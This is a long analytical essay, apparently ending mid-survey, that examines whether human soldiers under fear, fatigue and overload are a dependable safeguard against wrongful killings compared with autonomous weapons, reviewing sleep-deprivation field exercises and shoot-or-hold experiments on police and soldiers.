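# Human judgment under combat stress as a safeguard in the use of lethal force

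## The claim that a human must decide, and the objection from combat stress

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the early 2010s governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over whether armies may use such weapons against people. Much of the case against them rests on the claim that a person who decides whether to fire is a safeguard who prevents wrongful killings, and that no machine can fill that role. The usual reply is that humans in war are frightened, short of sleep and sometimes enraged, and for those reasons shoot the wrong people.

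The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law). Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one whose sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that matches a stored profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition therefore covers landmines as well as robots with artificial intelligence, but not software that only advises a commander. Whoever switches the weapon on will probably not know which person or object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where.

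Armies have mostly aimed such weapons at missiles, radars and warships, while an operator watches and can cancel the attack. They have also used them against people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, and a case in July 2026 in which such weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

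### The children with toy guns

Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban in its report *Losing Humanity*, which includes an imagined scene. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. Human Rights Watch argued that a human soldier would feel for the mother, understand that her children were only playing, and see that nobody meant any harm. A machine might register one person running towards it and two more with weapons.

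In 2023 the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, kept the scene and changed the soldier. He is now a new recruit, awake for thirty-six hours and terrified of dying, who has recently watched a close friend from basic training being killed. The fighting around him is loud, hot and dangerous. The boys are fifteen, old enough to kill him, and their guns look real. To hold his fire he has to get four things right:

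1. He must read the mother's face as frightened and not angry. Heller cites research by Nicola Binetti and colleagues, who found that people carry different mental pictures of how each emotion looks, and often take fear for sadness and sadness for anger. (The exact slip in the scene, from fear straight to anger, is not one that Heller reports from them.)
2. He must see that the boys are playing. He is holding a rifle himself, and Jessica Witt and James Brockmole found that students with a gun in their hands were more likely to see guns in other people's. Memory pushes the same way, since people overrate the chance of an event when a vivid example comes easily to mind.
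3. He must put these observations together and conclude that the boys are taking no part in the fighting. Heller gives no separate example of this step going wrong, but his material on anger suggests one: angry soldiers are more likely to ignore new information.
4. He must lower his weapon. Here the failure is physical. His finger may tighten by reflex, and then even a soldier who has understood the scene can kill.

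Heller concludes that this soldier is "very likely to make a serious mistake", and that any one such mistake leaves the children dead. The second claim goes too far, because the mother's face and the boys' behaviour are separate clues to the same fact, and a soldier who misreads one may still notice the other. The studies behind the four steps show that particular steps become less dependable, but they don't measure how often people fail at the whole sequence. But the perceptive soldier in the Human Rights Watch version is equally invented.

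Where the guns are visibly toys, Heller treats the problem as one of recognising objects, which machines do well. He mentions a commercial scanner that identifies certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty, though such a scanner might also flag a convincing toy. Where the guns look real and the mother shouts no telltale word such as "play" or "toy", he concedes that a human would understand her fear and the boys' game better than a machine could. He objects, however, that a person who has this ability may not be able to use it under fire.

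### What the law asks a person to see and weigh

Distinction is the rule that fighters may direct attacks only at enemy fighters and military objects, never at civilians, people who have surrendered, or the wounded and sick who are out of the fight. A civilian loses this protection while he takes a direct part in the fighting, which is why it matters so much whether the boys are playing. A shot at someone who is not a lawful target is a wrongful shot, even if the shooter honestly believed the target was lawful.

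Distinction is sometimes simple. Heller points out that a person in enemy uniform who has neither surrendered nor fallen wounded is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and recognising a uniform requires no insight into his mind. Other cases are much harder. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he means to help the other side. The theft looks the same in both cases. A soldier laying down a rifle to raise his hands may move much like one about to shoulder it, and a wounded man may gesture incoherently from pain. Someone's status can change within seconds, and in cases of doubt the law presumes that a person is a civilian. The ICRC admits that these determinations "are already complex for human decision-makers", which supports Heller's side of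 the argument as much as its own.

Proportionality is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Applying it requires estimating both and weighing one against the other, although they have no common unit. Someone may have to weigh the wrecking of vital civilian infrastructure against the destruction of one tank and its four soldiers. They also need to know about people out of sight and plans beyond their own unit. Proportionality hardly arises in the toy-gun scene, because the question there is whether the boys are targets at all. It matters more when a commander orders a strike on a building. Experiments in which one person faces one possible target are therefore relevant mainly to distinction.

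### What critics credit the human with

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the boldest claim for human understanding. He holds that people have a powerful capacity, sharpened by millennia of primate evolution, to interpret one another's actions and identify the intentions behind them, and that recognising surrender is fundamentally a matter of recognising an intention. The roboticist Noel Sharkey applies the same idea to wars in which the enemy wears no uniform: "Humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot."

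Human Rights Watch adds that human qualities, including compassion and the capacity for mercy, supply both legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians. A soldier who could lawfully fire may still not want to. Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer writing on the ICRC's blog, develops this into a defence of emotion in general. She argues that empathy and caution restrain violence where the rules are hard to apply, and she quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that combatants should feel "deep inhibitions" about attacking non-combatants. Wilson grants that emotions also produce revenge killings and calculated cruelty, but she does not estimate which effect is larger, and much of the practical question depends on the answer.

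Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a human being should make each decision to use force afresh, mainly because a machine without morality or mortality "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision," even if it is more accurate than a person. He was more cautious about other human strengths, saying only that people, though fallible, at least *might* have compassion and intuition.

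The ICRC's legal argument depends less on the soldier's abilities. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC argues that the law places duties on human beings, who must judge each attack in its context and answer for that judgement, whereas a weapon working from a general profile cannot allow for all the signs that a person is protected. Its public statements have since become more urgent. In August 2026, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026). For that month's treaty talks, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly, and on 3 December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call for a ban.

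### Combat stress and its parts

In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller find two assumptions in the legal case for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its supporters state openly that machines will never be able to comply with the law of war, and they assume without saying so that human soldiers reliably do. Against the second assumption, Trabucco and Heller cite, among other evidence, the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces lost 35 Bradley fighting vehicles and Abrams tanks, 27 of them to friendly fire. That share is large partly because the enemy destroyed so few vehicles, and the figures do not separate the effects of stress from those of darkness, distance or poor communications. They do show trained crews making the basic error of identification that the principle of distinction forbids, although the victims here were their own side rather than civilians.

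Combat stress is the combined load of fear, sleep loss, physical strain, time pressure, information overload, grief and anger on people who fight. It is better treated as four things, because the evidence for each comes from different sources, though writers on both sides often treat it as one.

Acute fear lasts seconds or minutes. It narrows perception and encourages what psychologists call ballistic decision-making, in which someone acts without checking the consequences. Researchers can produce a mild form of this fear in a training hall. Fatigue builds up over days, slowing reactions and wearing down attention. It does this even in people who are in no danger, so researchers can measure it fairly directly in military exercises.

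Mental overload comes from having too much to do at once. A tank gunner has to pick out targets, work the gun and listen to the commander with limited attention, so each task leaves less for the others. Someone rested and unafraid can still be overloaded, as can a person at a screen far from the fighting.

Anger and grief outlast the events that cause them. Anger can also lead a person to blame people who had nothing to do with the original injury. Researchers cannot reproduce the death of a soldier's friend in an experiment, so the evidence on real combat losses has to come from surveys of troops and histories of particular incidents. Heller's discussion of negative emotions covers anger but not grief, although the recruit he describes has just lost a friend.

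That recruit is under all four loads at once. Results for one load may not hold for the others, and the combined effect may not be the sum of the separate effects.

If stress impairs soldiers' judgement, they might still prevent some wrongful killings. Even firm evidence of impairment would not show whether a machine would do better, and Trabucco and Heller acknowledged that no systematic comparison of soldiers with autonomous weapons yet existed.

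### Deciding, checking and refusing

The soldier facing the children acts as a safeguard by judging what he sees and deciding whether to fire. Critics usually picture this role, and it is the one most exposed to stress because the person who must judge is also in danger. Whether he prevents wrongful killings on balance depends on what would replace him. A cautious machine might also have spared the children, and he might shoot someone it would have left alone.

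A human can also check a machine or another person. For example, an operator may watch an automatic missile defence system and be able to cancel its attack, or an officer may question a pilot's identification of a target. People who do this often work away from direct danger, which removes some of the fear, but they still face overload and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

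A soldier who refuses to fire on prisoners, even under orders, needs an inhibition strong enough to survive fear of the enemy and of his own superiors, but he does not need to read an ambiguous scene well. Such an inhibition can save lives even if it works only occasionally, provided the other soldiers' conduct stays the same. The deep inhibitions McMahan describes are of this kind, and poor scores on a target-recognition test are weak evidence that soldiers lack them.

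### Claims that do not depend on reliability

Some objections to autonomous weapons would stand even if machines were proven to make fewer mistakes than humans. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus says one could imagine a technically perfect killer robot, fully obedient to the law, and still oppose it. Daniele Amoroso and colleagues hold that human dignity gives a reason for a ban that no improvement in performance could override. On such views the wrong lies in treating a person as an object for mechanical processing, so counting the errors of exhausted cadets does not answer the objection. Heller accepts this: "There is no way to rebut such arguments", he writes, since one either grants their premises or does not. He responds instead by pointing to weapons that states have long used without much ethical objection, such as bombers, whose crews at 25,000 feet know no more about the people below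 than a machine would.

Combat stress does bear on a related claim, that people who kill grasp the seriousness of it at the time. Heller quotes Daniel Lim, who calls the battlefield arguably the worst possible place to expect such reflection. Heyns's principle can still hold if he meant that a human *ought* to decide, even if frightened soldiers never reflect. But if he meant that whoever kills a person owes that person real reflection, a great many killings by humans also fail to meet that requirement.

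Several of the same critics accept that results matter too. Sparrow allows that there would be a strong case for using autonomous weapons if they killed fewer non-combatants than human troops, whatever the other ethical concerns. Heyns went further and said there might be an obligation to use machines if they could comply with the law better than people.

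## Field exercises: soldiers' thinking after days without sleep

The recruit in Heller's version of the toy-gun scene has been awake for thirty-six hours. Military researchers have kept soldiers awake for two or three times as long and tested them during that time, so anyone who doubts a tired soldier's judgement can cite measurements. Those measurements are a poorer guide to the effects of fear, which affects the brain through a different mechanism from sleep loss.

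### Adrenaline, cortisol and the need for sleep

Within a second or so of someone noticing a threat, the nervous system speeds up the heart and prompts the adrenal glands to release adrenaline, which raises blood pressure and frees sugar for the muscles. Meanwhile, cells in the brainstem release noradrenaline, a related chemical that makes a person alert. A moderate amount sharpens concentration, but a large amount weakens the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain people use to direct their attention, hold a few facts in mind (working memory) and stop an action they have already begun. Attention then fixes on whatever looks most dangerous, such as a gun, and the person falls back on habit.

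Cortisol, a hormone from the same glands, peaks some twenty to thirty minutes after the threat begins and helps the body keep up its effort. A soldier who decides in two seconds whether to shoot therefore does so before that threat has changed his cortisol much, although earlier frights may already have raised it.

Sleep loss does its damage gradually. Adenosine, which has a sedative effect, builds up in the brain during waking hours, and the urge to sleep (sleep pressure) grows with it. Caffeine keeps people alert by blocking adenosine's action. Alertness also follows a daily rhythm set by the body clock and is lowest between about three and six in the morning. According to *Effects of Continuous Operations (CONOPS) on Soldier and Unit Performance* (Belenky, Krueger and colleagues, 1987), a review for the US Army, a tired person drops into microsleeps of one to ten seconds, during which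 performance stops. Between these lapses he is less aroused, cannot keep his attention on one thing for long, and loses mood and initiative. Performance suffers badly on long, dull tasks and on tasks whose pace someone else sets. Well-practised skills hold up better. People who can choose their own pace often stay accurate by slowing down, but that is not much help to a soldier who thinks an opponent is about to fire.

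In *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, Belenky, Penetar and colleagues cite preliminary brain scans in which the brain used less glucose after two days without sleep, particularly in the frontal areas. If this finding holds, exhaustion and strong fear may both weaken impulse control. The two might therefore make each other worse, but the scans are not evidence that they do.

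The chart that some trainers of police and soldiers use to tie such effects to heart rate is folklore. It puts the loss of fine finger control at 115 beats a minute, for example, and the loss of rational thought at 175. A fit soldier who sprints up a hill can reach 175 and still reason clearly, and two equally frightened people may have quite different pulses. There is better support for the looser idea that some arousal helps and a great deal of it harms, sooner on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Cortisol is a poor gauge of judgement too. When researchers put police officers through a simulated emergency, changes in the officers' cortisol were unrelated to ratings of their skill.

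### Hell Week and the 53-hour exercise

Candidates for the SEALs, the US Navy's special operations force, go through a week of round-the-clock training with very little sleep, which they call Hell Week. Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997), in *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance*, tested 68 of them before it began and again after about 73 hours. Harris Lieberman, a member of the team, was the lead author when the trial appeared in a scientific journal in 2002. Every ability that the researchers measured had declined:

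| Test | Change from baseline after about 73 hours |
|---|---|
| Watching a screen for a signal | Signals detected fell from 90 to 53 per cent |
| Pressing the right one of four keys | At least twenty times as many failures to respond in time |
| Matching a pattern from memory | 16 per cent fewer correct answers, 42 per cent slower |
| Learning a sequence | 23 per cent more errors, 63 per cent longer to finish |
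| Rifle shooting | Shot groups 136 per cent larger, sighting time up by half |

These losses reflect the heavy physical and mental strain of Hell Week as well as lost sleep. They would probably have been larger without caffeine, which about three-quarters of the trainees had taken roughly an hour before testing. Doses of 200 or 300 milligrams improved vigilance, reaction time and learning, but not shooting. However, part of the decline may be due to the time of day, because the baseline tests took place in the early evening and the first Hell Week session after ten at night.

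Trainees mostly erred by missing signals or not responding in time, errors that in combat would mean not firing. They also gave 181 per cent more false positives on the vigilance test, but the scoring counted any response later than two seconds as a false positive, so the increase is not clear evidence that they were more inclined to fire. Tired people may become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or they may need less evidence before acting (a lower firing threshold). Only a test that cleanly separates missed signals from false positives can show which has happened.

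A second study, *Severe decrements in cognition function and mood induced by sleep loss* (Lieberman, Bathalon and colleagues, 2005), followed soldiers through an intense 53-hour Army exercise that simulated combat. The men were short of sleep, food and water in the heat. Their vigilance, reaction time, memory and reasoning all deteriorated severely, so large declines can occur in less than three days if the other conditions are bad enough.

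Lieberman's group has likened losses on this scale to the effects of a blood alcohol level of 0.1 per cent, which is over the legal limit for driving in every American state. The comparison is useful as a measure of slowed reactions and wandering attention, but it could mislead readers about how an exhausted soldier behaves with a weapon. Alcohol makes people bolder as well as slower, and these tests did not measure boldness. The soldiers also did not have to decide whether somebody was a lawful target.

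Their cortisol levels indicated little stress, which is surprising for an exercise meant to imitate battle. The most likely explanation is that hunger, heat and lack of sleep caused most of the damage and fear played a small part. The paper's full title also attributes the damage to sleep loss, heat, dehydration and undernutrition, and does not mention fear. The cortisol evidence is not conclusive, because levels vary with the time of day and a sample taken hours after a scare can miss its effect. But experienced soldiers who know that the enemy is pretending have little reason to be afraid. The exercise therefore supports Heller's point about his recruit's thirty-six hours awake, but offers little evidence about the recruit's terror of dying.

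Charles Morgan, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the 2005 paper, has studied conditions closer to real fear. His subjects were trainees at military survival schools, where they go through mock captivity and interrogation, which does raise cortisol sharply. About a day after their release, he asked them to pick out their interrogators. They did far worse with an interrogator who had confronted them physically than with one who had only questioned them. Both interrogations took place in the same sort of camp, so hunger and tiredness cannot easily explain the difference. Morgan and his colleagues later found that misleading information after the event could also alter trainees' memories of it.

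These are failures of memory. A soldier can perceive someone correctly and still be unable to describe him the next day. The failures are most directly relevant to investigations of shootings, but they also count against the common belief that terror makes a face unforgettable. Asking soldiers afterwards is therefore a risky way to judge how well they perceive under fire.

### Straight shooting and wandering eyes

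British Army psychologists tested more directly how well tired infantrymen could shoot. Diana Haslam's *The Military Performance of Soldiers in Continuous Operations* describes two exercises from the 1970s, Early Call I and II. In the second, ten trained infantrymen dug and defended a position for 90 hours with no scheduled sleep, then for six more days with four hours a night. They took two shooting tests each day. In one, they fired five rounds at a fixed mark in their own time, and Haslam measured how tightly the shots were grouped. In the other, they watched an arc of ground for twenty minutes while nine targets popped up for five seconds each, 100 to 300 metres away, after waits of ten seconds to seven minutes.

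Lack of sleep did not clearly affect the soldiers' shooting at fixed targets. Their shots spread on one morning, but a cold wind was blowing in their faces. When rested, the men hit 68 per cent of the pop-up targets, and without sleep their performance fell by 20 per cent from that level. After the earlier exercise, soldiers admitted that their eyes had wandered from the places where targets appeared, and Haslam concluded that sleep loss impairs attention but not shooting skill.

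Belenky and colleagues later described a larger contrast. Citing a 1987 chapter by Haslam and P. Abraham, they wrote that after 90 hours awake a soldier shoots as tight a group as ever, but his performance against pop-up targets drops to below 10 per cent of baseline. That figure cannot be right for the 90-hour exercise in Haslam's own report, where the men still hit nearly half the targets even if the 20 per cent drop she reported means twenty percentage points. Unless the chapter drew on another trial, the lower figure is a mistake and the loss was moderate.

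Soldiers' shooting does not always stay accurate when they lose sleep. The SEAL trainees' shot groups more than doubled in size during Hell Week. Yet 13 volunteers who went through a shorter simulation, with marches, battle drills and little food or sleep, shot as well as they did in a control period, while their vigilance and short-term memory declined. Physical strain may explain the difference, since Haslam's second exercise was only moderately demanding and the men spent three hours every evening in a warm building.

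More important for distinction, every figure that popped up on Haslam's range was a proper target. A soldier could fail by missing it or looking elsewhere, but he could not shoot a civilian. The experiment therefore cannot show whether sleepless soldiers fire more wrongful shots. Testing that would require some figures that soldiers should not shoot.

The soldiers' reasoning suffered much more than their aim. By the third day without sleep, they scored about 35 per cent of their rested level on a logic test and about half of it on decoding messages. If deciding whom to shoot is more like the logic test than like marksmanship, a unit could still shoot accurately long after it had become unreliable at choosing targets.

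### Artillery teams and the hospital

*Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*, by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, describes a simulation with four five-man artillery teams from the US 82nd Airborne Division. These teams work behind the guns, where they take requests for fire over the radio, plot the targets on a map and calculate how to aim. The researchers put them in a tent inside a climate-controlled chamber and fed them a scripted battle. Two of the teams were told that the work might last 86 hours. One withdrew after 45 hours. The other withdrew after 48, having made several errors that would have endangered friendly troops. The remaining two teams faced stints of 38 hours with a rest between them.

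Part of a team's job is to check that a target is not a hospital, school or church. According to Belenky and colleagues, the teams could still calculate range and bearing accurately after 36 hours, but after about 24 they had stopped updating the map that showed where everyone was. Early on, when the researchers called for fire on a hospital, a team would consult the map and question the request. Later, without a current map, it fired without hesitation.

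The men failed as a check on someone else's order. Nobody was shooting at them, and the chamber was kept at 20 to 24 degrees, so neither fear nor heat can explain the failure. They had neglected a routine task that gave them the information they needed to act on their moral feelings about hospitals, so those feelings need not have changed. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only four teams and no rested team working the same hours for comparison.

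Belenky heard of a similar lapse in combat when he interviewed crews after the 1991 Gulf War. After more than 48 hours of broken sleep, an American platoon destroyed a column of Iraqi armoured vehicles in the dark, then fired on two of its own Bradley fighting vehicles, whose crews escaped unhurt. The men who fired believed they were shooting forwards when they were actually shooting along their own line. They could still shoot accurately but had lost their sense of direction, as one would expect from sleep loss, although night fighting can disorient rested crews as well.

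### Larsen's order to fire

Rolf Larsen's experiment, published in 2001, put exhausted people much closer to the choice in the toy-gun scene. His subjects were Norwegian military students, first and second lieutenants, who were short of sleep and under severe stress. They had orders to fire live ammunition at human-shaped dummies. When the moment came, the targets turned out to be living people. (Larsen can hardly have let live rounds fly at them, so somebody must have made the weapons or the ammunition safe without telling the students.)

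Fifty-nine per cent of the students fired. The other 41 per cent all said they held their fire because they noticed people in the target area, but only one tried to warn the others.

Heller uses the experiment as part of his evidence, and it does support him in that 59 per cent of the students pulled the trigger. But the figure doesn't show how many knowingly shot at people. Some may have looked at the target area and seen the dummies they expected. Others may have seen people and obeyed anyway, like most of the volunteers in the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Larsen cites. Better sensors might help a soldier who fails to notice people, but they would not help one who notices them and shoots because he has been told to.

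Though tired and stressed, the 41 per cent who held fire did what critics of autonomous weapons hope a human will do. A weapon instructed to hit human shapes, with no means of telling a dummy from a person, would have fired every time. However, if four students faced the same target and each independently had a 41 per cent chance of holding fire, all four would hold fire less than 3 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real soldiers watch one another, but it shows why the missing warnings are so serious. A student who silently lowers his rifle leaves people exposed to fire from the others.

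The experiment does not isolate the effect of stress and lost sleep, because Larsen had no group of rested students facing the same surprise. Perhaps nearly all rested students would have held their fire, or perhaps half would have fired because the order, the setting and the expectation of dummies were enough.

### From exercises to combat

Most field studies share that gap to some degree, and most also impose several hardships at once. When soldiers lose sleep, march, sweat and go hungry in the same week, researchers can't tell afterwards whether the effects add up, multiply or appear only past some threshold. Research on heat and sleep loss still has this problem, so commanders have to treat the combination as dangerous without knowing how dangerous it is. Vrijkotte, Roelands and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained military operations and cognitive performance*, found it hard even to quantify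 the losses, because stress affects different mental abilities in different ways and the tests of each ability vary in complexity.

Results vary widely. In Belenky and colleagues' 1987 review, people who worked without a break on the message traffic of a simulated headquarters fell to 40 per cent of their starting performance after 48 hours, but tank crews drove, communicated and fired for 48 hours without a serious loss of performance. The tank study is among the better ones because ten control crews ran the same course with a day's rest between sessions. While keeping watch from a standstill, the sleepless crews spotted fewer targets than the control crews and took longer to spot them, but they shot about as well. No single figure for the percentage of judgement soldiers lose per day awake would fit both studies.

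Fear in combat could worsen the effects of fatigue, or it could rouse a drowsy soldier. Haslam thought the stimulus of battle was unlikely to offset the impairment enough, but did not give her reasons. Soldiers can also leave an exercise, as both artillery teams with the longer assignment did. In a war, a team would presumably have kept firing in the state that made these teams want to stop.

The parachutists and SEAL candidates in these exercises were fit and unusually determined, and about three-quarters of those who start SEAL training never finish, so ordinary conscripts might do worse. People also differ in how much sleep they need. Most adults need six to eight hours, but a few manage on less than three and a half and others want ten or more. Leadership has some effect as well. In Early Call I, an experienced sergeant-type leader kept about half of a platoon going for nine days on an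 hour and a half of sleep a night, though a less well-led platoon with three hours still performed better.

Riflemen in the field do not always go days without sleep. When Walter Reed researchers followed units through two weeks of mock battles in the Californian desert, members of squads and vehicle crews averaged between seven and eight hours of sleep a night, while staff at battalion and brigade level got little more than four. In that exercise, the people who planned the fighting, and who in war would weigh up a strike on a building, were more tired than the soldiers who would meet civilians face to face.

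Fatigue, unlike mortal fear, has a known remedy in sleep. In Early Call II, a single four-hour sleep after 90 hours awake raised logical reasoning from 35 to 60 per cent of its rested level. By the sixth day, reasoning had reached about 80 per cent at the midday and late-night tests, and pop-up shooting had recovered fully. A long sleep at the end, averaging nineteen and a half hours, removed the remaining deficit. Extra sleep beforehand also helps, according to the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, which advises soldiers to sleep more in the two weeks before night or continuous operations. Full recovery from the harshest courses takes longer. *Historisk gjennomgang av studier utført av FFI på Krigsskolens stridskurs*, the Norwegian defence research review of the Military Academy's ranger course, reports that sleep returns to normal in about a week and the body recovers completely in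 two to three months.

Where an army can rotate its soldiers, it is fair to compare a machine with a rested soldier, but often an army can't. Belenky and colleagues wrote in 1987 for American planners who did not expect to be able to rotate tank crews efficiently. Practice at going without sleep can't replace rotation, since the review found no sign that it helps people cope better the next time. After several days of short nights, people may even stop feeling sleepier while their sleep debt continues to grow, so a soldier's own judgment that he is fit to decide is unreliable.

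The timing of rest also matters. Haslam's soldiers slept from 1:45 to 5:45 a.m., and she tested them as soon as they woke. On those tests, their reasoning stayed at about 35 per cent of normal for the rest of the exercise, no better than after three days awake.

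## Shoot-or-hold experiments with anxious and tired shooters

Other researchers have built experiments in which, unlike on Haslam's range, shooters can shoot the wrong person. A police officer or soldier stands before a screen or a firing lane, and somebody appears who is either drawing a gun or holding a phone, a wallet or nothing. In some versions, a camouflage pattern or a painted sign distinguishes enemies from friends. The shooter has about a second to fire or hold.

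In each trial, the shooter fires at a threat, fails to fire at a threat, holds fire on someone harmless, or fires at someone harmless, which is a wrongful shot. Researchers usually test the same people twice, once calm or rested and once frightened or tired, and compare the errors.

### Sensitivity and the firing threshold

Wrongful shots may increase because shooters recognize threats less accurately or because they need less evidence before firing. Better optics may help with the first problem by making it easier to tell a phone from a gun, but they won't help a shooter who fires before looking.

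Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two. It treats every person who appears as leaving the shooter with an impression of danger, weak or strong. Threats leave stronger impressions on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the shooter fires whenever the impression passes his threshold. Let H be the share of threats he fires at and F the share of harmless people he fires at. Then:

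Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the shooter is guessing, and a d′ of 3 is close to perfect. When c is negative, the shooter leans towards firing.

In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017) tested 20 American infantrymen on two days. On one day, each man spent 49 minutes at a computer, pressing a button for every digit from 1 to 9 except 3. On the other, he watched a documentary about trains for the same time. After each session he went to a live-fire range, where green silhouettes popped up for six-tenths of a second, 25 to 100 metres away. He was to shoot if the white lines on a silhouette formed a T and hold fire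 if one line slanted. Four in five silhouettes were ones he should shoot.

After the documentary, the men fired at 93.7 per cent of the proper targets and 32 per cent of the others. After the tiring task, the figures were 92.8 and 48 per cent.

| | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the documentary | 1.53 | −0.47 | 2.00 | −0.53 |
| After the tiring task | 1.46 | −0.05 | 1.51 | −0.70 |

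The threshold fell a little, but the main change was in sensitivity. Had the threshold alone moved far enough to produce 48 per cent wrongful shots, the men would also have fired at about 97 per cent of the proper targets, and they didn't. (The calculation uses group averages, so it is approximate.)

The soldiers may have seen as clearly as before despite their lower d′. Head and colleagues suspect that shooting at target after target gets a soldier into a rhythm, so that he fires even when he has noticed the slanted line. The tiring task had already used up much of the same ability to stop a movement. The soldiers' aim was as good as before, which fits Haslam's finding that men without sleep could still shoot accurately at a fixed target. But the soldiers in Head's study were under orders to sleep at least seven hours, so less than an hour of dull mental work was enough to impair their decisions.

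Heller appears to count this experiment twice. Citing a 2020 article by Kristy Martin and colleagues, he writes that 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to shoot wrongly. He then says that other researchers extended the work and found that the error rate "more than doubled (33%)". Both figures very probably come from Head's 20 men, whose wrongful shots rose by half, from 32 to 48 per cent. The increase is 16 percentage points, and 16 is a third of 48.

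### Police officers under return fire

Fear seems to act more on the threshold. In the experiment that writers on this subject cite most often, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012, *Shoot or don't shoot?*) put 36 Dutch police officers, with 15 years' service on average, five metres from a life-size video. Suspects appeared suddenly and either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered. In half of the session, an air cannon shot plastic balls at the officers' legs when a suspect was armed. In the other half, it was present but switched off. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, Tactical Science's detailed newsletter summary of the paper, the balls struck each officer five to seven times.

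The officers shot 11.8 per cent of the surrendering suspects with the cannon off and 18.3 per cent with it on, according to the review of eye-tracking research in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (Li and Cui, 2026). That is a rise of about 55 per cent, although Heller quotes the original paper's statement that wrong responses "almost doubled".

The officers seem to have fired on less evidence when the cannon was on. They shot armed suspects slightly faster (after 467 milliseconds instead of 493). Their wrongful shots came 80 to 100 milliseconds sooner than their correct ones, too soon for the sight of a weapon to have prompted them. Twenty officers wore eye trackers, which recorded almost no change in where they looked or for how long. Many said afterwards that with the cannon on, the first glimpse of a suspect was often enough to make them shoot.

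Fear can also reduce the information a shooter takes in. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, officers facing return fire blinked three times as often and had their eyes shut 2.6 per cent of the time instead of 0.65 per cent, but only seven officers took part. In the 2012 experiment, the suspects appeared so abruptly that the officers had little time to look anywhere else, so the set-up may have produced the steady gaze.

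A knife attack gives a clearer example of the threshold for shooting changing while perception stays the same. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), officers under high threat shot an approaching suspect earlier than officers under low threat, but their judgements of his distance did not change, so they were treating the same distance as more dangerous.

The officers had some reason to hurry. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues found that a suspect with his gun pointing at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire. An officer who already had his weapon trained on the suspect took 380 milliseconds to fire back. Someone who waits to see the gun come up may therefore fire too late. A frightened person who shoots on less evidence of a threat improves his own chances but is more likely to shoot someone harmless.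 The air cannon created the same trade-off, because only armed suspects could hurt the officers.

*Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in 54 police recruits, who lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button to shoot. An opponent drew either a gun or a phone. When a mistake or a slow reaction could bring an electric shock, the recruits shot armed opponents faster and more accurately, but they also shot more of those with phones. A lower threshold for shooting should produce both changes. In a smaller group of 22 civilians, the threat of a shock improved shooting at armed opponents without clearly increasing shots at those with phones.

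### Soldiers and the threat of a shock

The evidence from soldiers is more mixed. In *Different profiles of decision making and physiology under varying levels of stress*, Gamble, Vettel and colleagues (2018) asked 26 military men to tell friends from foes. Errors led to a vibration in the low-stress condition and an electric shock in the high-stress one, and the men shot more friends under threat of shock. Heller reports that Gamble and colleagues wrote that the men "shot at more targets, friend or foe" and attributed this to self-preservation. This again suggests a lower threshold for shooting. But the men were shocked for missing a foe as well as for wounding a friend, so the penalty gave them no reason to prefer shooting. They may have acquired that preference in training. Gamble and colleagues call the overall pattern adaptive, a sign of ingrained expertise that helps buffer the effects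 of stress, which is generous given that the men shot more friends.

A larger experiment found no such effect. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) had 79 American soldiers decide whether to shoot virtual figures whose camouflage marked them as friendly or hostile. Each soldier wore a belt that delivered a shock after errors on one day and a vibration on the other. The soldiers were less confident under threat of shock, but neither their ability to tell friend from foe nor their threshold for shooting changed reliably.

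The soldiers may not have been afraid. Each had set his own shock level by trying stronger shocks until he no longer wished to go on, and the researchers then used the level below his highest. Anxiety scores stayed in the range for little or no anxiety. Each man also made only 15 shooting decisions a day, too few to measure a small change well. The result can't rule out an effect of strong fear, but it is a reason not to assume that any unpleasant threat will make soldiers shoot more.

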